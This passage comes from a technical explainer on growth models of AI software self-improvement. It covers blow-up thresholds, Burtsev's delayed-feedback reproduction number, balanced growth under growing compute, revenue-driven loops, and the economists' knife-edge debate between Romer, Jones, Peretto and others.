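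Very small positive values of s can also make the average blow-up date infinite. Suppose a forecaster is certain that r is above one but considers every s between 0 and 0.2 equally likely. In the worked example, the median blow-up date is then 7.2 years away. There is a 10% chance that it is more than 36 years away and a 1% chance that it is more than 360 years away, because a tenfold smaller s puts the date ten times further off. The chance that the date is more than t years away falls only as 1/t, which is too slow for the average to be finite. Li and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their model, in which improvements arrive at random moments. If the exponent has a positive probability density at its critical value, the mean waiting time is infinite, even though the explosion is certain for every positive exponent. A forecaster who thinks r may be only just above one should therefore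 report a median or a range, because the mean is infinite.

### Solow's two hundred years

Growth economists met the same arithmetic in models of capital. The economist Robert Solow, in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), worked out what happens if capital has slightly increasing returns, as part of a criticism of models that need the returns to be exactly constant. He holds labour fixed and lets output equal K^(1+h), where K is the stock of capital. The economy invests a fixed share of its output, so

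dK/dt = (saving rate) × K^(1+h).

Solow's equation is the feedback equation with capital in place of software and h in place of s. He chooses h = 0.05, which he describes as a fairly small degree of increasing returns. Raising capital by 20% then raises output by a little over 21%, which he suggests might not be distinguishable from constant returns in data. He sets the saving rate at 0.1 and the capital stock at about one year's output, for "a country like Germany or France". Capital therefore starts by growing 10% a year, and output becomes infinite after 1/(0.1 × 0.05) = 200 years. He notes that employment growth would bring the date forward.

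The calculation is correct. By the 1/s rule, with h = 0.05 the growth rate doubles after 20 doublings of capital, a roughly million-fold increase, which takes the first 100 years. Growth is then 20% a year, and capital reaches infinity after another 100 years.

The date of the blow-up depends heavily on the initial growth rate. Solow calls his ratio of capital to output conservative, but a larger ratio would delay the blow-up. If capital were worth three years' output, it would initially grow 3.3% a year, and the blow-up would be 600 years away. Software in the worked example starts at a growth rate of 1.39 a year, about fourteen times Solow's, so the same exponent of 0.05 leads to a blow-up after 14 years. An s of 0.05 with λ = 1 corresponds to r = 1.053. A value of r that would matter only in the distant future for a national economy could therefore matter within one or two decades for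 software, provided software can double more than twenty times.

Solow also considers the reply that the blow-up can be ignored because it might be a million years away. With his saving rate and capital stock, a delay that long would require h to be 0.00001. He points out that nobody could distinguish such an exponent from zero.

### Small leads in a delayed loop

The feedback equation assumes that an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a better method has to go through testing, training and deployment before it contributes to further research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay, called the generation time, to the model and examines whether a small increase in capability above its baseline grows or fades as it passes round the loop.

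His capability measure, x, is logarithmic. It records how far the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks, at a fixed standard, has fallen, so each halving of cost adds ln 2. Progress follows

dx/dt = b f(x) e^Φ.

Here b is the baseline productivity of research, which includes human effort and money. The function f(x) falls as x rises because progress gets harder, and the hardness σ is its proportional rate of decline. The feedback term Φ rises by χa for each unit of capability that existed one generation time, τ, earlier. The factor a is the boost to research that better AI could give without obstacles, and χ is the fraction of that boost that remains after the development process. Slow human review or failed evaluations would lower χ.

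The reproduction number is the ratio of the two effects:

R = χa / σ.

Burtsev arrives at it by taking a reference path that advances at speed v and adding a small lead ξ. The lead makes research harder at once, which lowers the speed by vσ for each unit of ξ. One generation time later it makes research more productive, which raises the speed by vχa for each unit. Hence

dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ).

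Trying a solution proportional to e^(μt) gives a condition on the amplification rate μ:

μ + vσ = vχa e^(−μτ).

If R is below one, every solution of this condition describes a lead that shrinks. At R = 1, μ = 0 is a solution, so a lead can persist unchanged. If R is above one, there is a solution with positive μ, so the lead grows.

The feedback equation from the earlier sections is a special case of Burtsev's model. If x is ln A and effort equals cA, then σ is β, χa is λ, and R is r. With no delay, the condition gives μ = s g, which is also the proportional rate at which the growth rate rises in the exact solution. Burtsev's model has the same threshold but changes how fast a process moves away from it.

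Close to the threshold, the amplification rate is approximately

μ ≈ vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ).

The numerator is zero at R = 1, so μ is small just above it, and the delay in the denominator makes μ smaller still. At r = 1.05, with the starting speed of the worked example, a lead of 1% takes about 10.5 years to grow to 2% without a delay. With a generation time of six months, the value Burtsev uses in his simulations, it takes about 18 years.

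Faster research shortens these times only up to a point. Dividing the condition on μ by vσ and letting v grow very large leaves R e^(−μτ) = 1, so

μ → ln R / τ.

In this limit, each trip round the loop multiplies the lead by R. A lead takes about 14 trips to double at R = 1.05 and about 4 at R = 1.2. With a six-month generation time, doubling takes at least 7 years at R = 1.05 and at least 1.9 years at R = 1.2, however many researchers or chips a company adds. Only a shorter generation time or a larger R can shorten these times.

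### Why the crossing is hard to see

Two of Burtsev's conclusions about measurement follow from these formulas. First, a system can cross the threshold well before anyone notices, because μ passes smoothly through zero and the system at first amplifies its gains so slowly that its progress resembles ordinary acceleration. Second, fast progress is poor evidence of a crossing, because the speed v multiplies both the damping term and the feedback term and so cancels out of R. More money, people or baseline compute can raise v while R stays below one.

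In a worked example, software with r = 0.95 and an initial doubling time of one month becomes a million times as efficient in 2.4 years, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. Software with r = 1.05 and an initial doubling time of six months takes 7.3 years. Someone judging by speed alone would wrongly identify the first as self-amplifying. Burtsev therefore argues for measuring the components of R directly over successive development cycles, instead of inferring the regime from a benchmark's slope.

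Burtsev illustrates a barely supercritical system with a simulation in which capability runs from 0 today to a fixed limit of 1 and research gets harder as the limit approaches. Markers at 0.5 and 0.8 stand for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and for much stronger systems. Without feedback, capability reaches the markers after 24 and 96 years. In the "weak supercriticality" scenario, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06, and drops back below one when capability is about 0.3, before AGI. Capability shows no obvious takeoff but reaches the markers after 12.9 and 24.7 years. In another scenario, feedback is weaker and R never reaches one, but capability still reaches the second marker 22 years earlier than without feedback. Feedback can thus speed progress up considerably even if R never reaches one or exceeds it only briefly. The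 dates themselves are weak evidence of real timing, because Burtsev chose the parameters to produce different kinds of behaviour and says that no direct estimates constrain the main ones.

Software feedback can cross the threshold without measurements inside any one laboratory showing it. In Burtsev's extension to several research groups, each group has its own reproduction number and also gains from the others through published work, shared tools and staff who change employers. Suppose two equal laboratories each have an internal R of 0.9, and each gains a further 0.15 from the other's advances. The pair's reproduction number is then 1.05, so improvements grow as they pass back and forth, although either laboratory would be below the threshold on its own.

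## Below one: slowing growth and the fixed rate it approaches

When the feedback parameter r is below one, each round of software progress adds too few AI researchers to make up for how much harder the next improvements are to find. If the stock of compute is fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency falls toward zero. If compute grows steadily, the growth rate approaches a fixed value above zero, which may be lower or higher than the rate it started from.

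With returns below one, progress slows if investment only keeps the same chips running, but it can speed up if investment buys more chips every year. Epoch AI's statement that the rate of progress gradually decelerates "even with continued investment" in AI-driven research holds in the first case but may not in the second.

### Fixed compute

In the worked example, the solution for r = 0.8 can be written as a fourth power of a straight line in time:

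A(t) = (1 + t/2.9)^4, with t in years.

The curve follows the fourth power of time, measured from a point 2.9 years before it begins. Software becomes 16 times as efficient each time the time since that point doubles, so the first sixteenfold gain takes 2.9 years, the next 5.8 and the one after that 11.5. With λ = 1, the power is r/(1 − r), which is 1 at r = 0.5, 4 at r = 0.8 and 9 at r = 0.9. Duplicated research raises the power, for example to 8 at r = 0.8 if λ = 0.5.

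The growth rate is 4 divided by the number of years on the longer clock. It starts at 1.39 per year and falls to about 0.17 per year after 20 years. A faster start makes little difference to the growth rate by then. If software initially doubled every month instead of every six months, its growth rate after 20 years would still be only about 0.20 per year, although the software would be about 800 times more efficient than in the slower case.

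Large gains take a very long time. At r = 0.8, a trillionfold gain takes about 2,900 years. Cunningham and colleagues call this regime "fizzling out" and define it with all outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, held constant.

### Compute that grows at a steady rate

Now let compute grow at a constant rate n. Under full automation, research effort is compute times software efficiency, so effort grows at n + g. Software can grow at a constant rate only if the extra effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty, which means λ(n + g) = βg. Dividing by β and solving for g gives

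g = r(n + g),

g* = n r / (1 − r).

In economics, a balanced growth path is one on which everything grows at a constant rate, and g* is the balanced growth rate. The units don't matter as long as both rates use the same ones. If compute doubles once a year and r is 0.8, software doubles four times a year.

Without the feedback loop, effort growing at rate n would make software grow at rn, which is the result Jones reached for a growing population of human researchers. The loop multiplies that rate by 1/(1 − r), a factor of five at r = 0.8, because software improvements raise research effort and lead to further improvements. One doubling of compute yields r doublings of software in the first round, r² in the second and r³ in the third, and the sum r + r² + r³ + … equals r/(1 − r). At r = 0.8 the first three rounds add 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, and all the rounds together add four doublings, five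 times as many as the first round alone. As r approaches one, each round is nearly as large as the one before, so the sum grows without bound.

With λ = 1, software at late times is proportional to the total chip-years spent on research, raised to the power r/(1 − r), whether compute is fixed or growing. A fixed stock of chips adds the same number of chip-years every year, so software grows as a power of time. If the stock doubles at regular intervals, the total grows exponentially, and so does software. If a company instead adds a constant number of chips each year, the total grows as the square of time. At r = 0.8, software then grows as the eighth power of time, and its growth rate still falls toward zero. Software therefore keeps a fixed growth rate only if compute keeps doubling at regular intervals.

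### The path to the balanced rate

Away from the balanced rate, the growth rate itself changes. Its proportional change is λ times the growth rate of effort minus β times the growth rate of software, which gives

dg/dt = g (λn − (β − λ) g).

The term λn is the push from new chips, and (β − λ)g is the drag from harder research, net of the help from better software. This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows toward the limit its environment can support. It becomes simple when written for the reciprocal of g:

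1/g(t) = 1/g* + (1/g0 − 1/g*) e^(−λnt).

The current doubling time is proportional to 1/g, so the gap between it and its final value shrinks exponentially. With λ = 1, that gap halves every time compute doubles.

If software's growth rate g starts far below g*, it first rises almost exponentially, at the rate λn, because the drag is still small. It rises fastest at half of g* and then levels off, tracing an S-shaped curve. If g starts above g*, it falls, quickly at first and then more gently.

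The next table shows both directions for r = 0.8 and λ = 1, with software starting at two doublings a year. Figures in brackets are A as a multiple of its starting value.

| Years | Compute fixed | Compute doubles every four years | Compute doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 doublings a year (1) | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| 1 | 1.5 (3.3) | 1.7 (3.6) | 2.7 (5.1) |
| 2 | 1.2 (8.2) | 1.5 (11) | 3.2 (39) |
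| 4 | 0.8 (32) | 1.3 (81) | 3.8 (5,200) |
| 8 | 0.5 (203) | 1.1 (2,400) | 4.0 (270 million) |
| Eventual rate | 0 | 1 | 4 |

With compute doubling every four years, n is a quarter of a doubling a year, and software slows from two doublings a year to one. With compute doubling every year, software speeds up to four doublings a year. Growth therefore slows to a fixed rate only if it starts above g*. In this example, software would keep its starting pace if compute doubled every two years. Hardware has recently grown much faster than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, which at r = 0.8 would take software to about seven doublings a year. However, the estimate covers all AI chips, and a laboratory's stock of research chips may grow faster or slower.

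Dividing the growth rate of software by that of research effort gives the exact value of r only on the balanced path, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that this method may fail if AI's help pushes research off that path. In the example, r is always 0.8, and software initially grows by two doublings a year. If compute doubles every year, effort initially grows by three doublings a year, so the method gives 0.67. If compute doubles every four years, effort initially grows by 2.25 doublings a year, so the method gives 0.89. The method understates r while growth is speeding up and overstates it while growth is slowing.

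### How quickly growth settles

With λ = 1 and r = 0.8, software growth comes within 10% of its balanced rate after 3.2 years if compute doubles every year, and after 9.8 years if compute doubles every four years. If researchers duplicate much of one another's work, so that λ = 0.5, both times double but the balanced rate stays the same.

A higher r raises the balanced rate and moves it further from the starting rate. The table below assumes λ = 1, compute that doubles every year, and the same starting rate of two software doublings a year.

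| r | Balanced rate (software doublings a year) | Time to come within 10% of it | Gain in A by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 years | 10 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 years | 625 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.0 years | 10^8 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 6.3 years | 10^18 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 8.8 years | 10^98 |

The times lengthen slowly, but the gains in the last column soon become implausible. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the effective limit 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond full automation. If so, software at r = 0.95 would reach the limit before its growth had settled, and at r = 0.99 it would do so while its growth rate was still climbing almost as fast as compute. The balanced rate is therefore a poor guide to observed growth when r is close to the threshold.

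### When revenue buys the chips

So far we have taken n as given. In practice, AI companies buy chips with revenue, or with money from investors who expect revenue. Better software should bring in more of both, which adds a feedback loop through the economy. Epoch AI notes that hyperbolic growth from software alone requires considerably stronger conditions than hyperbolic growth from software and hardware together.

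A simple version needs only one new parameter. Suppose a company's revenue depends on the total AI work its chips can do, which is compute times software efficiency. Let a 1% rise in that work raise revenue by η%, and let the company spend a constant share of revenue on new chips. On a steady path, compute then grows as fast as revenue, so n = η(n + g). Software still follows g = r(n + g). Adding the two equations gives

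n + g = (r + η)(n + g).

Steady growth is possible only if r + η equals one. If the sum is larger, growth accelerates. If it is smaller, the growth rates of both software and compute fall toward zero, because nothing outside the loop sustains them. With r = 0.8, growth therefore accelerates if η is above 0.2. The balanced rate gives the same result. At r = 0.8, each doubling of compute eventually brings four doublings of software, and growth accelerates if those four doublings pay for more than one further doubling of compute.

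Suppose η is 0.3, software initially doubles twice a year, and compute initially doubles every 18.5 months, which keeps the two growth rates in proportion. Both growth rates then double in 4.9 years, and the formula reaches infinity after 9.8 years, although software alone would have slowed down. With η at 0.1, the loop is too weak to cause acceleration, but it still delays the slowdown. Software's doubling time eventually lengthens by about half a month each year, compared with two months when compute is fixed.

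Economists have studied a similar loop between ideas and ordinary capital, such as machines and buildings. In their model, capital does some of the tasks in both production and research, while the number of workers stays constant. Each sector on its own has diminishing returns. A 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the condition for explosive growth, but the economist Philip Trammell noticed that its proof was faulty. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) presents a shorter proof, produced by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025.

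The proof raises capital and ideas to powers chosen to cancel each one's diminishing returns on itself. The speed at which ideas accumulate then depends only on capital, and the speed at which capital accumulates depends only on ideas, apart from depreciation. Each dependence has an exponent, and growth is explosive if the product of the two exponents, which Jones calls the "loop gain", is above one. For example, if capital does half the tasks in both sectors and the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the existing stock of ideas, growth is explosive when a 1% rise in ideas raises output by more than 0.5%. Depreciation does not move the threshold, because new investment eventually outgrows it. In the simple model of software and chips, the corresponding loop gain is r/(1 − r) times η/(1 − η), which is above one exactly when r + η is.

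### The general condition

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to any number of research sectors. In its model, progress in one sector can make research in others more productive, automation strengthens these links, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the diminishing returns in each sector. A sector whose growth would slow on its own can therefore take part in explosive growth.

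With many sectors, a matrix tracks how each sector affects the others. Cunningham and colleagues, who apply the result to AI, list five quantities that accumulate: algorithmic efficiency, training compute, data, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Each entry is how much faster one quantity accumulates when another rises by 1%. The matrix for the simple model of software and chips, with r = 0.8, λ = 1 and η = 0.3, has four entries.

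| | Software rises by 1% | Compute rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software improvement | +0.75% | +1% |
| Speed of adding compute | +0.3% | +0.3% |

Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix exceeds one. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a particular mix of inputs without changing their proportions. Here the mix is a 1% rise in software and a 0.37% rise in compute, and the factor is 1.12. Software then improves 1.12% faster and the company adds chips 0.41% faster. Both speeds rise by a larger percentage than the stocks, so both growth rates go up. At η = 0.2 the largest eigenvalue is exactly one, and at η = 0 it is 0.75, which is 1 + s for software alone.

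Cunningham and colleagues reduce the test for their five quantities to a single condition: the sum of three terms must exceed one for growth to accelerate. The first term is the software loop, which corresponds to r. The second is the loop in which capabilities raise output, output funds training compute and data, and these raise capabilities again. The third covers output that funds research compute. The condition assumes that the stocks of chips and data grow in proportion to output in the long run, and that neither the direct effect of past ideas on new ones nor the loop through training compute and data is strong enough to accelerate growth by itself.

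The terms are easier to compare under some simplifying assumptions. Let η now stand for the percentage rise in output when capabilities rise by 1%. Suppose that software and training compute raise capabilities equally, that research effort is AI capability times the compute that runs it, and that data doesn't matter. The condition then becomes

r + η + ηr > 1.

At r = 0.8, the condition holds if η is above 0.11. This threshold is lower than the simple model's 0.2 because extra compute now also trains better AI. The middle term doesn't involve AI research. If it were above one, revenue from better AI would be enough to fund ever better AI, even if researchers found no algorithmic improvements.

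The three-term condition requires five response rates that the software-only condition doesn't, and nobody has good estimates for all of them. The response of output is especially uncertain because output can mean one AI company's revenue or a whole economy's GDP. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with notable exceptions. For the wider economy, they cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. A single company's loop can therefore be strong while the economy's loop is weak. But the company's loop depends on buying more chips without driving up their price, which becomes less realistic as its purchases grow. AI companies also fund much of their spending with outside investment,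 so their chip purchases can outpace revenue for a while and later fall back.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation of their model, calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, so that pace is a central assumption. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives a rough 50% chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself, about 65% for the loop through better chip technology and about 80% for the loop through chip production. Forethought considers acceleration still more likely when all three work together. These odds are judgements, which the piece explains only qualitatively.

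The economic loops are also slower than the software loop, because more chips require sales, orders, factories, buildings and electricity, and eventually more raw materials. Acceleration that depended on reinvestment would therefore more plausibly take years than weeks. Investing a larger share of revenue would make it happen sooner, but would not change whether the condition holds. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calibration partly because those loops are slower. They also note that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026, a kind of delay that the software loop alone would not face.

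## Exactly one: exponential growth and the knife-edge objection

With a fixed stock of compute, software efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals only if the feedback parameter is exactly one. Economists call this need for an exact value a knife-edge condition. They were arguing about whether a theory of growth can rest on such a condition long before anyone applied their equations to AI software.

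### The objection in growth economics

The dispute concerned Romer's 1990 model, whose law of motion is

dA/dt = δ E A,

which is the general law with λ = 1 and β = 0. Steady growth from a constant E requires the exponent on A to be exactly one. If the exponent were 0.95, growth would fade toward zero, and if it were 1.05, technology would become infinite at a finite date.

Jones objected on theoretical and empirical grounds. Existing ideas can help researchers by giving them better tools, or hold them back because the easy discoveries have already been made. Jones saw no theoretical reason why these two effects should combine to give an exponent of exactly one, and he called the value arbitrary. If the effects cancel, each researcher's output doesn't depend on the stock of ideas, and the exponent is zero.

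Exact values are easier to defend for factories. Adding a second identical factory with as many workers as the first should double output, so it is natural to assume constant returns to factories and workers together. Economists call this the replication argument. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) point out in *Endogenous Growth* that it doesn't apply to scientific knowledge, because making the same discovery twice adds nothing.

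The empirical objection is that the number of researchers multiplied while growth stayed roughly constant. In Romer's model, five times as many researchers should turn growth of 2% a year into 10%. Over the last century the population grew greatly, and the share of people doing research grew even faster. Yet *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports that American output per person grew by 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95% a year from 1950 to 1994, and describes a constant trend as a reasonable first approximation for the whole period.

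The empirical objection is stronger than the theoretical one. Suppose technology grows 2% a year and the number of researchers stays constant. If β is 0.05 instead of Romer's zero, growth is still 1.9% a year after fifty years, a difference hardly anyone would notice. But if the feedback parameter for the US economy is the 0.32 that Epoch AI quotes, β is about 3.1 (with λ = 1), and growth falls to about 0.5% a year over the same period. Romer's model would be a good approximation if β were close to zero, but Jones's evidence suggests that it is far from zero.

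The economist Philip Trammell lists several other explanations for the evidence in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, including the entrepreneur Patrick Collison's suggestion that red tape and changes in culture have made researchers less productive. If Collison is right, estimates that attribute the whole decline in progress per unit of research effort to ideas getting harder to find put β too high and r too low. Trammell's best guess is that harder ideas account for most of the decline, but not all of it.

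### Jones's alternative

Jones kept Romer's view that research produces growth but let β be positive, so technology grows steadily as long as research effort grows steadily. Changing r changes the growth rate, but growth stays steady, so the model doesn't need an exact exponent on A. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on something outside it.

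That outside factor is population. As Jones summarises the argument in a later paper, everyone can use an idea once it exists, so income per person depends on the number of researchers. The growth rate of income per person therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which in the end is how fast the population grows. If the theory is right and the world population stops growing, growth in living standards eventually stops too. In 2003, Dalgaard and Kreiner cited United Nations projections that the total population of the G7 countries would be about the same in 2050 as in 1998.

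Jones's theory attributes all long-run growth to population growth, but he doesn't think population growth explains most growth over the past 75 years or so. He writes that this is "far from true historically". The American economy may therefore have grown at a nearly constant rate for decades without being on the steady path of his model. Inferring r from a smooth growth record is difficult for the same reason.

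### The linear equation in every steady-growth model

Jones's model avoids Romer's exact exponent but requires another one elsewhere. In Jones (1998), in *Population and Ideas*, he states that all growth models are linear in some sense, and that one can read the literature as a search for the right linear equation. A linear equation here is one of the form

dX/dt = constant × X.

Any quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate obeys this equation, so a model that produces steady growth must contain some quantity with an exponent of exactly one. That quantity is the stock of ideas in Romer's model and the number of people in Jones's.

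He argues that an exponent of one is better justified for population growth, since people reproduce in proportion to their numbers. A population twice as large has twice as many parents, which is close to a replication argument. Biology may justify the exponent at a given birth rate, but it doesn't keep that rate fixed, and the constant in the equation has varied. Population growth was hyperbolic for a long time and then slowed.

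Growiec (2010) generalizes the point. He reviews earlier work, including his own 2007 paper, which concluded that any model capable of exponential growth needs a knife-edge condition, because the assumption of exponential growth itself creates the requirement. His 2010 paper extends the result beyond exponential growth. The presence of a knife-edge therefore can't decide between Romer's and Jones's models. The choice between them depends on how plausible the exact value is where each model requires it, and on whether the rest of the model fits the evidence.

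### Replies to the objection

The best-known attack on knife-edge assumptions is Solow's, published a year before Jones's and aimed at models in which capital has exactly constant returns. Solow said one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck. Robert Lucas had already noted that slightly diminishing returns would make permanent growth impossible in his model, and Solow added that slightly increasing returns would send output to infinity. He saw more promise in modelling technological progress itself, and named Romer's 1990 paper as the pioneer. Jones then showed that Romer's paper also relied on a parameter having an exact value.

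Solow's article also suggests that a model can acceptably rely on an exact equality if something in the model restores it after a disturbance. An earlier growth model, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, allowed steady growth with stable employment only if the saving rate times the ratio of output to capital equalled the growth rate of the labour force plus that of labour productivity. These four numbers have unrelated causes, so Solow saw no reason why the equation should ever hold. The neoclassical model, which he helped to create, solved the problem by letting the ratio of output to capital adjust, so that market forces restore the equality. If labour becomes scarce, for example, wages rise, firms use more machines per worker, and the economy moves toward the equality.

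The most developed reply to Jones uses an adjustment of this kind. "Second-wave" models let the number of products grow with the population, so adding researchers leaves the effort per product unchanged and does not raise the growth rate. This removes the conflict with the evidence, but the early versions still assume an exponent of one on ideas. *Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto, 2018) presents a more general version that produces steady growth for a "thick set of parameter values" rather than a single value. In this model, output can rise more than proportionally with the factor that drives growth without making growth explosive.

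Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, explain how growth can be steady whether total returns to firms' knowledge are increasing, constant or decreasing. The returns affect firms' profits, which affect how many new products firms bring to market. New products change each firm's market share, which offsets the departure from constant returns. Each firm ends up with constant returns to its own research, so growth is steady. They also fit the model to a panel of countries since the industrial revolution and find evidence of increasing total returns.

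Trammell thinks these models avoid the knife-edge but have another problem. Nearly every second-wave model, including Peretto's, implies that a country could produce infinite output in almost no time by quickly shrinking its range of products. All the researchers would then work on the few products left, which would improve so fast that the gain outweighed the loss of variety. Trammell finds this implausible, especially since any country, or even a single firm, could have tried it. Under most parameter values, Peretto's model also gives hyperbolic growth if the number of products and total research effort stay fixed. Exponential growth in the model therefore depends on firms continuing to spread their research more thinly.

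Peretto's and Growiec's results may be compatible, although they seem to conflict. Peretto shows that steady growth survives changes in the parameters of a particular family of equations, while Growiec's claim is about the form equations must have for growth to be exponential at all. In Peretto's models the entry of new products produces the linear relation at the firm level, whereas Romer assumed it. That is an improvement, but it leaves open whether entry would still offset the returns so exactly if the equations had a different form.

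Dalgaard and Kreiner argue that the knife-edge arises because economists, for convenience, write the law of motion as a power of A. They instead let the growth rate depend on A in any way. Growth then continues without a rising population if the growth rate approaches a positive constant as A becomes very large, whatever it does before then. They ask why a new piece of information should ever be completely useless for finding further ideas.

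In Dalgaard and Kreiner's main example, new ideas depend on existing knowledge and on researchers, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is above one, the growth rate of knowledge falls to a fixed positive level even when the population is constant. If it is below one, the growth rate of knowledge settles at the population growth rate. The usual power-law equation assumes an elasticity of exactly one. Dalgaard and Kreiner see no reason to expect that value, so the models that Jones's followers prefer also rely on a parameter taking an exact value.

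The example still needs exactly constant returns to knowledge and researchers together, meaning that doubling both doubles the flow of new ideas. Raising the formula to the power 0.95 would again make growth fade to zero without population growth, even with an elasticity above one. Dalgaard and Kreiner also exclude explosive growth before they state their result. That is reasonable for national economies, which have shown no sign of exploding, but for software it would rule out one of the possible answers by assumption.

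Dalgaard and Kreiner also respond to another argument Jones makes from the evidence. In models like Romer's, government policy can change the long-run growth rate, but growth in rich countries stayed stable for decades while their tax systems changed considerably. Dalgaard and Kreiner suggest that taxes may slow growth while the public spending they fund speeds it up, so that the two effects nearly cancel. They add that policies favourable to growth may have hidden a tendency for growth to slow. Both suggestions are possible, but neither shows that the exponent on ideas is one.

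Temple (2003), in *The Long-Run Implications of Growth Theories*, argues that economists' traditional emphasis on long-run outcomes is often misguided and has led them to focus too much on knife-edge assumptions. The calculation above supports him, since setting β to 0.05 changes growth by only a tenth of a percentage point in fifty years. The distinction between fading, steady and explosive growth concerns what happens as time goes to infinity. Over a few decades, a model with an exponent of 0.95 can make almost the same predictions as one with an exponent of 1.

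### The exact value for software

Full automation changes the value of β required for steady growth. Romer's model requires β = 0, because its researchers are people and their number doesn't depend on A. With AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips, the condition becomes β = λ.

Romer's assumption therefore gives steady growth with a constant number of human researchers but hyperbolic growth in a fully automated laboratory. With λ = 1 and β = 0, the acceleration exponent s is 1, and technology becomes infinite after a time 1/g0. If technology was growing 2% a year when AI took over all research, and compute stayed fixed, this would happen fifty years later. Whether a model is on the knife-edge depends on the whole feedback loop, not just on the exponent on A in the law of motion.

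Solow's complaint about Harrod and Domar also applies to software. The exponents λ and β have different causes, and nothing in the feedback equation pushes one toward the other. If software growth speeds up, λ and β don't change, so growth keeps speeding up. An adjustment like Peretto's would require AI companies to spread their research across more and more separate products as their software improved. They might, but the models of software feedback don't include this.

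Epoch AI accordingly mentions this "knife-edged scenario" only in a footnote, where it sets the case aside for that post. Cunningham and colleagues keep all three regimes and label the exponential one "knife-edge". In their terms, it occurs when a 1% rise in A raises the speed of improvement by exactly 1%, counting every path by which A affects its own progress.

### Why steady past progress doesn't show that r is one

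AI software has improved roughly exponentially in recent years, but this doesn't show that r is close to one, because research effort grew as well. Software on a steady path grows r times as fast as effort, so a constant pace is compatible with any r. When software doubles every six months, as in the worked example, r is one if effort also doubles every six months, two if effort doubles once a year, and one half if effort doubles every three months.

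Economists faced the same problem with the American economy, whose nearly constant growth fits Romer's model if the number of researchers is constant and Jones's if it is rising. The growth curve alone isn't enough to tell which model is right. Jones could argue against Romer only because he had data on research inputs.

Even steady exponential progress from a constant human workforce would not show that r is one. If λ = 1 and r is one, then β is also one, and progress from a constant human workforce slows down. Exponential progress from a constant workforce would require β = 0, as in Romer's model, so observing it would be strong evidence that progress would accelerate once AI did the research.

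Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, and suggests that better hardware may let researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, past growth in software depended partly on growth in compute. With a fixed stock of chips, software might then improve more slowly than its past record implies, even if the number of AI researchers kept rising.

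### Exactly one with growing compute

At r = 1 the growth rate stays constant only if compute is constant too. When compute grows at a rate n, A drops out of the equation g = k e^(λnt) A^s, because s is zero:

g(t) = g0 e^(λnt).

The growth rate of software itself grows exponentially. Integrating once more gives

ln A(t) = ln A0 + (g0 / λn)(e^(λnt) − 1).

The logarithm of A now rises exponentially, whereas in ordinary exponential growth it rises in a straight line. This is double exponential growth. A stays finite at every date, however fast it grows. The table shows software that starts with two doublings a year, with r = 1 and λ = 1. Figures in brackets are A as a multiple of its starting value.

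| Years | Compute fixed | Compute doubles every four years | Compute doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 doublings a year (1) | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| 1 | 2 (4) | 2.4 (4.5) | 4 (7.4) |
| 2 | 2 (16) | 2.8 (27) | 8 (400) |
| 3 | 2 (64) | 3.4 (230) | 16 (1.2 million) |
| 4 | 2 (256) | 4 (3,000) | 32 (10 trillion) |

With λ = 1, software's growth rate doubles whenever compute does. If researchers duplicate much of one another's work, so that λ = 0.5, it doubles only when compute has quadrupled. Growth also becomes faster than exponential if a company adds the same number of chips every year. If each year's purchase equals the original stock and λ = 1, software that starts at two doublings a year reaches a rate of ten a year after four years.

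Reducing research compute has the opposite effect. Suppose a company with r = 1 moves half of its remaining research chips to other work each year. The growth rate then halves every year, and software levels off at 7.4 times its initial efficiency. With r fixed at 1, software growth can therefore speed up, stay steady or stop, depending on how the number of research chips changes.

Steady software growth requires g = r(n + g), where n is the growth rate of compute. At r = 1 this becomes g = n + g, which holds only if n is zero, so steady growth there requires exact values of both r and n. For any r below one, software growth moves toward its balanced rate when compute grows steadily, which is the kind of adjustment Solow wanted.

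This exponential growth also depends on a linear equation, here for the stock of chips. Compute must keep growing by a constant percentage, but chips don't reproduce as people do. If companies buy chips with the revenue from better software, steady growth again requires an exact value, now for the combined strength of the software and revenue loops.

### How far the objection reaches

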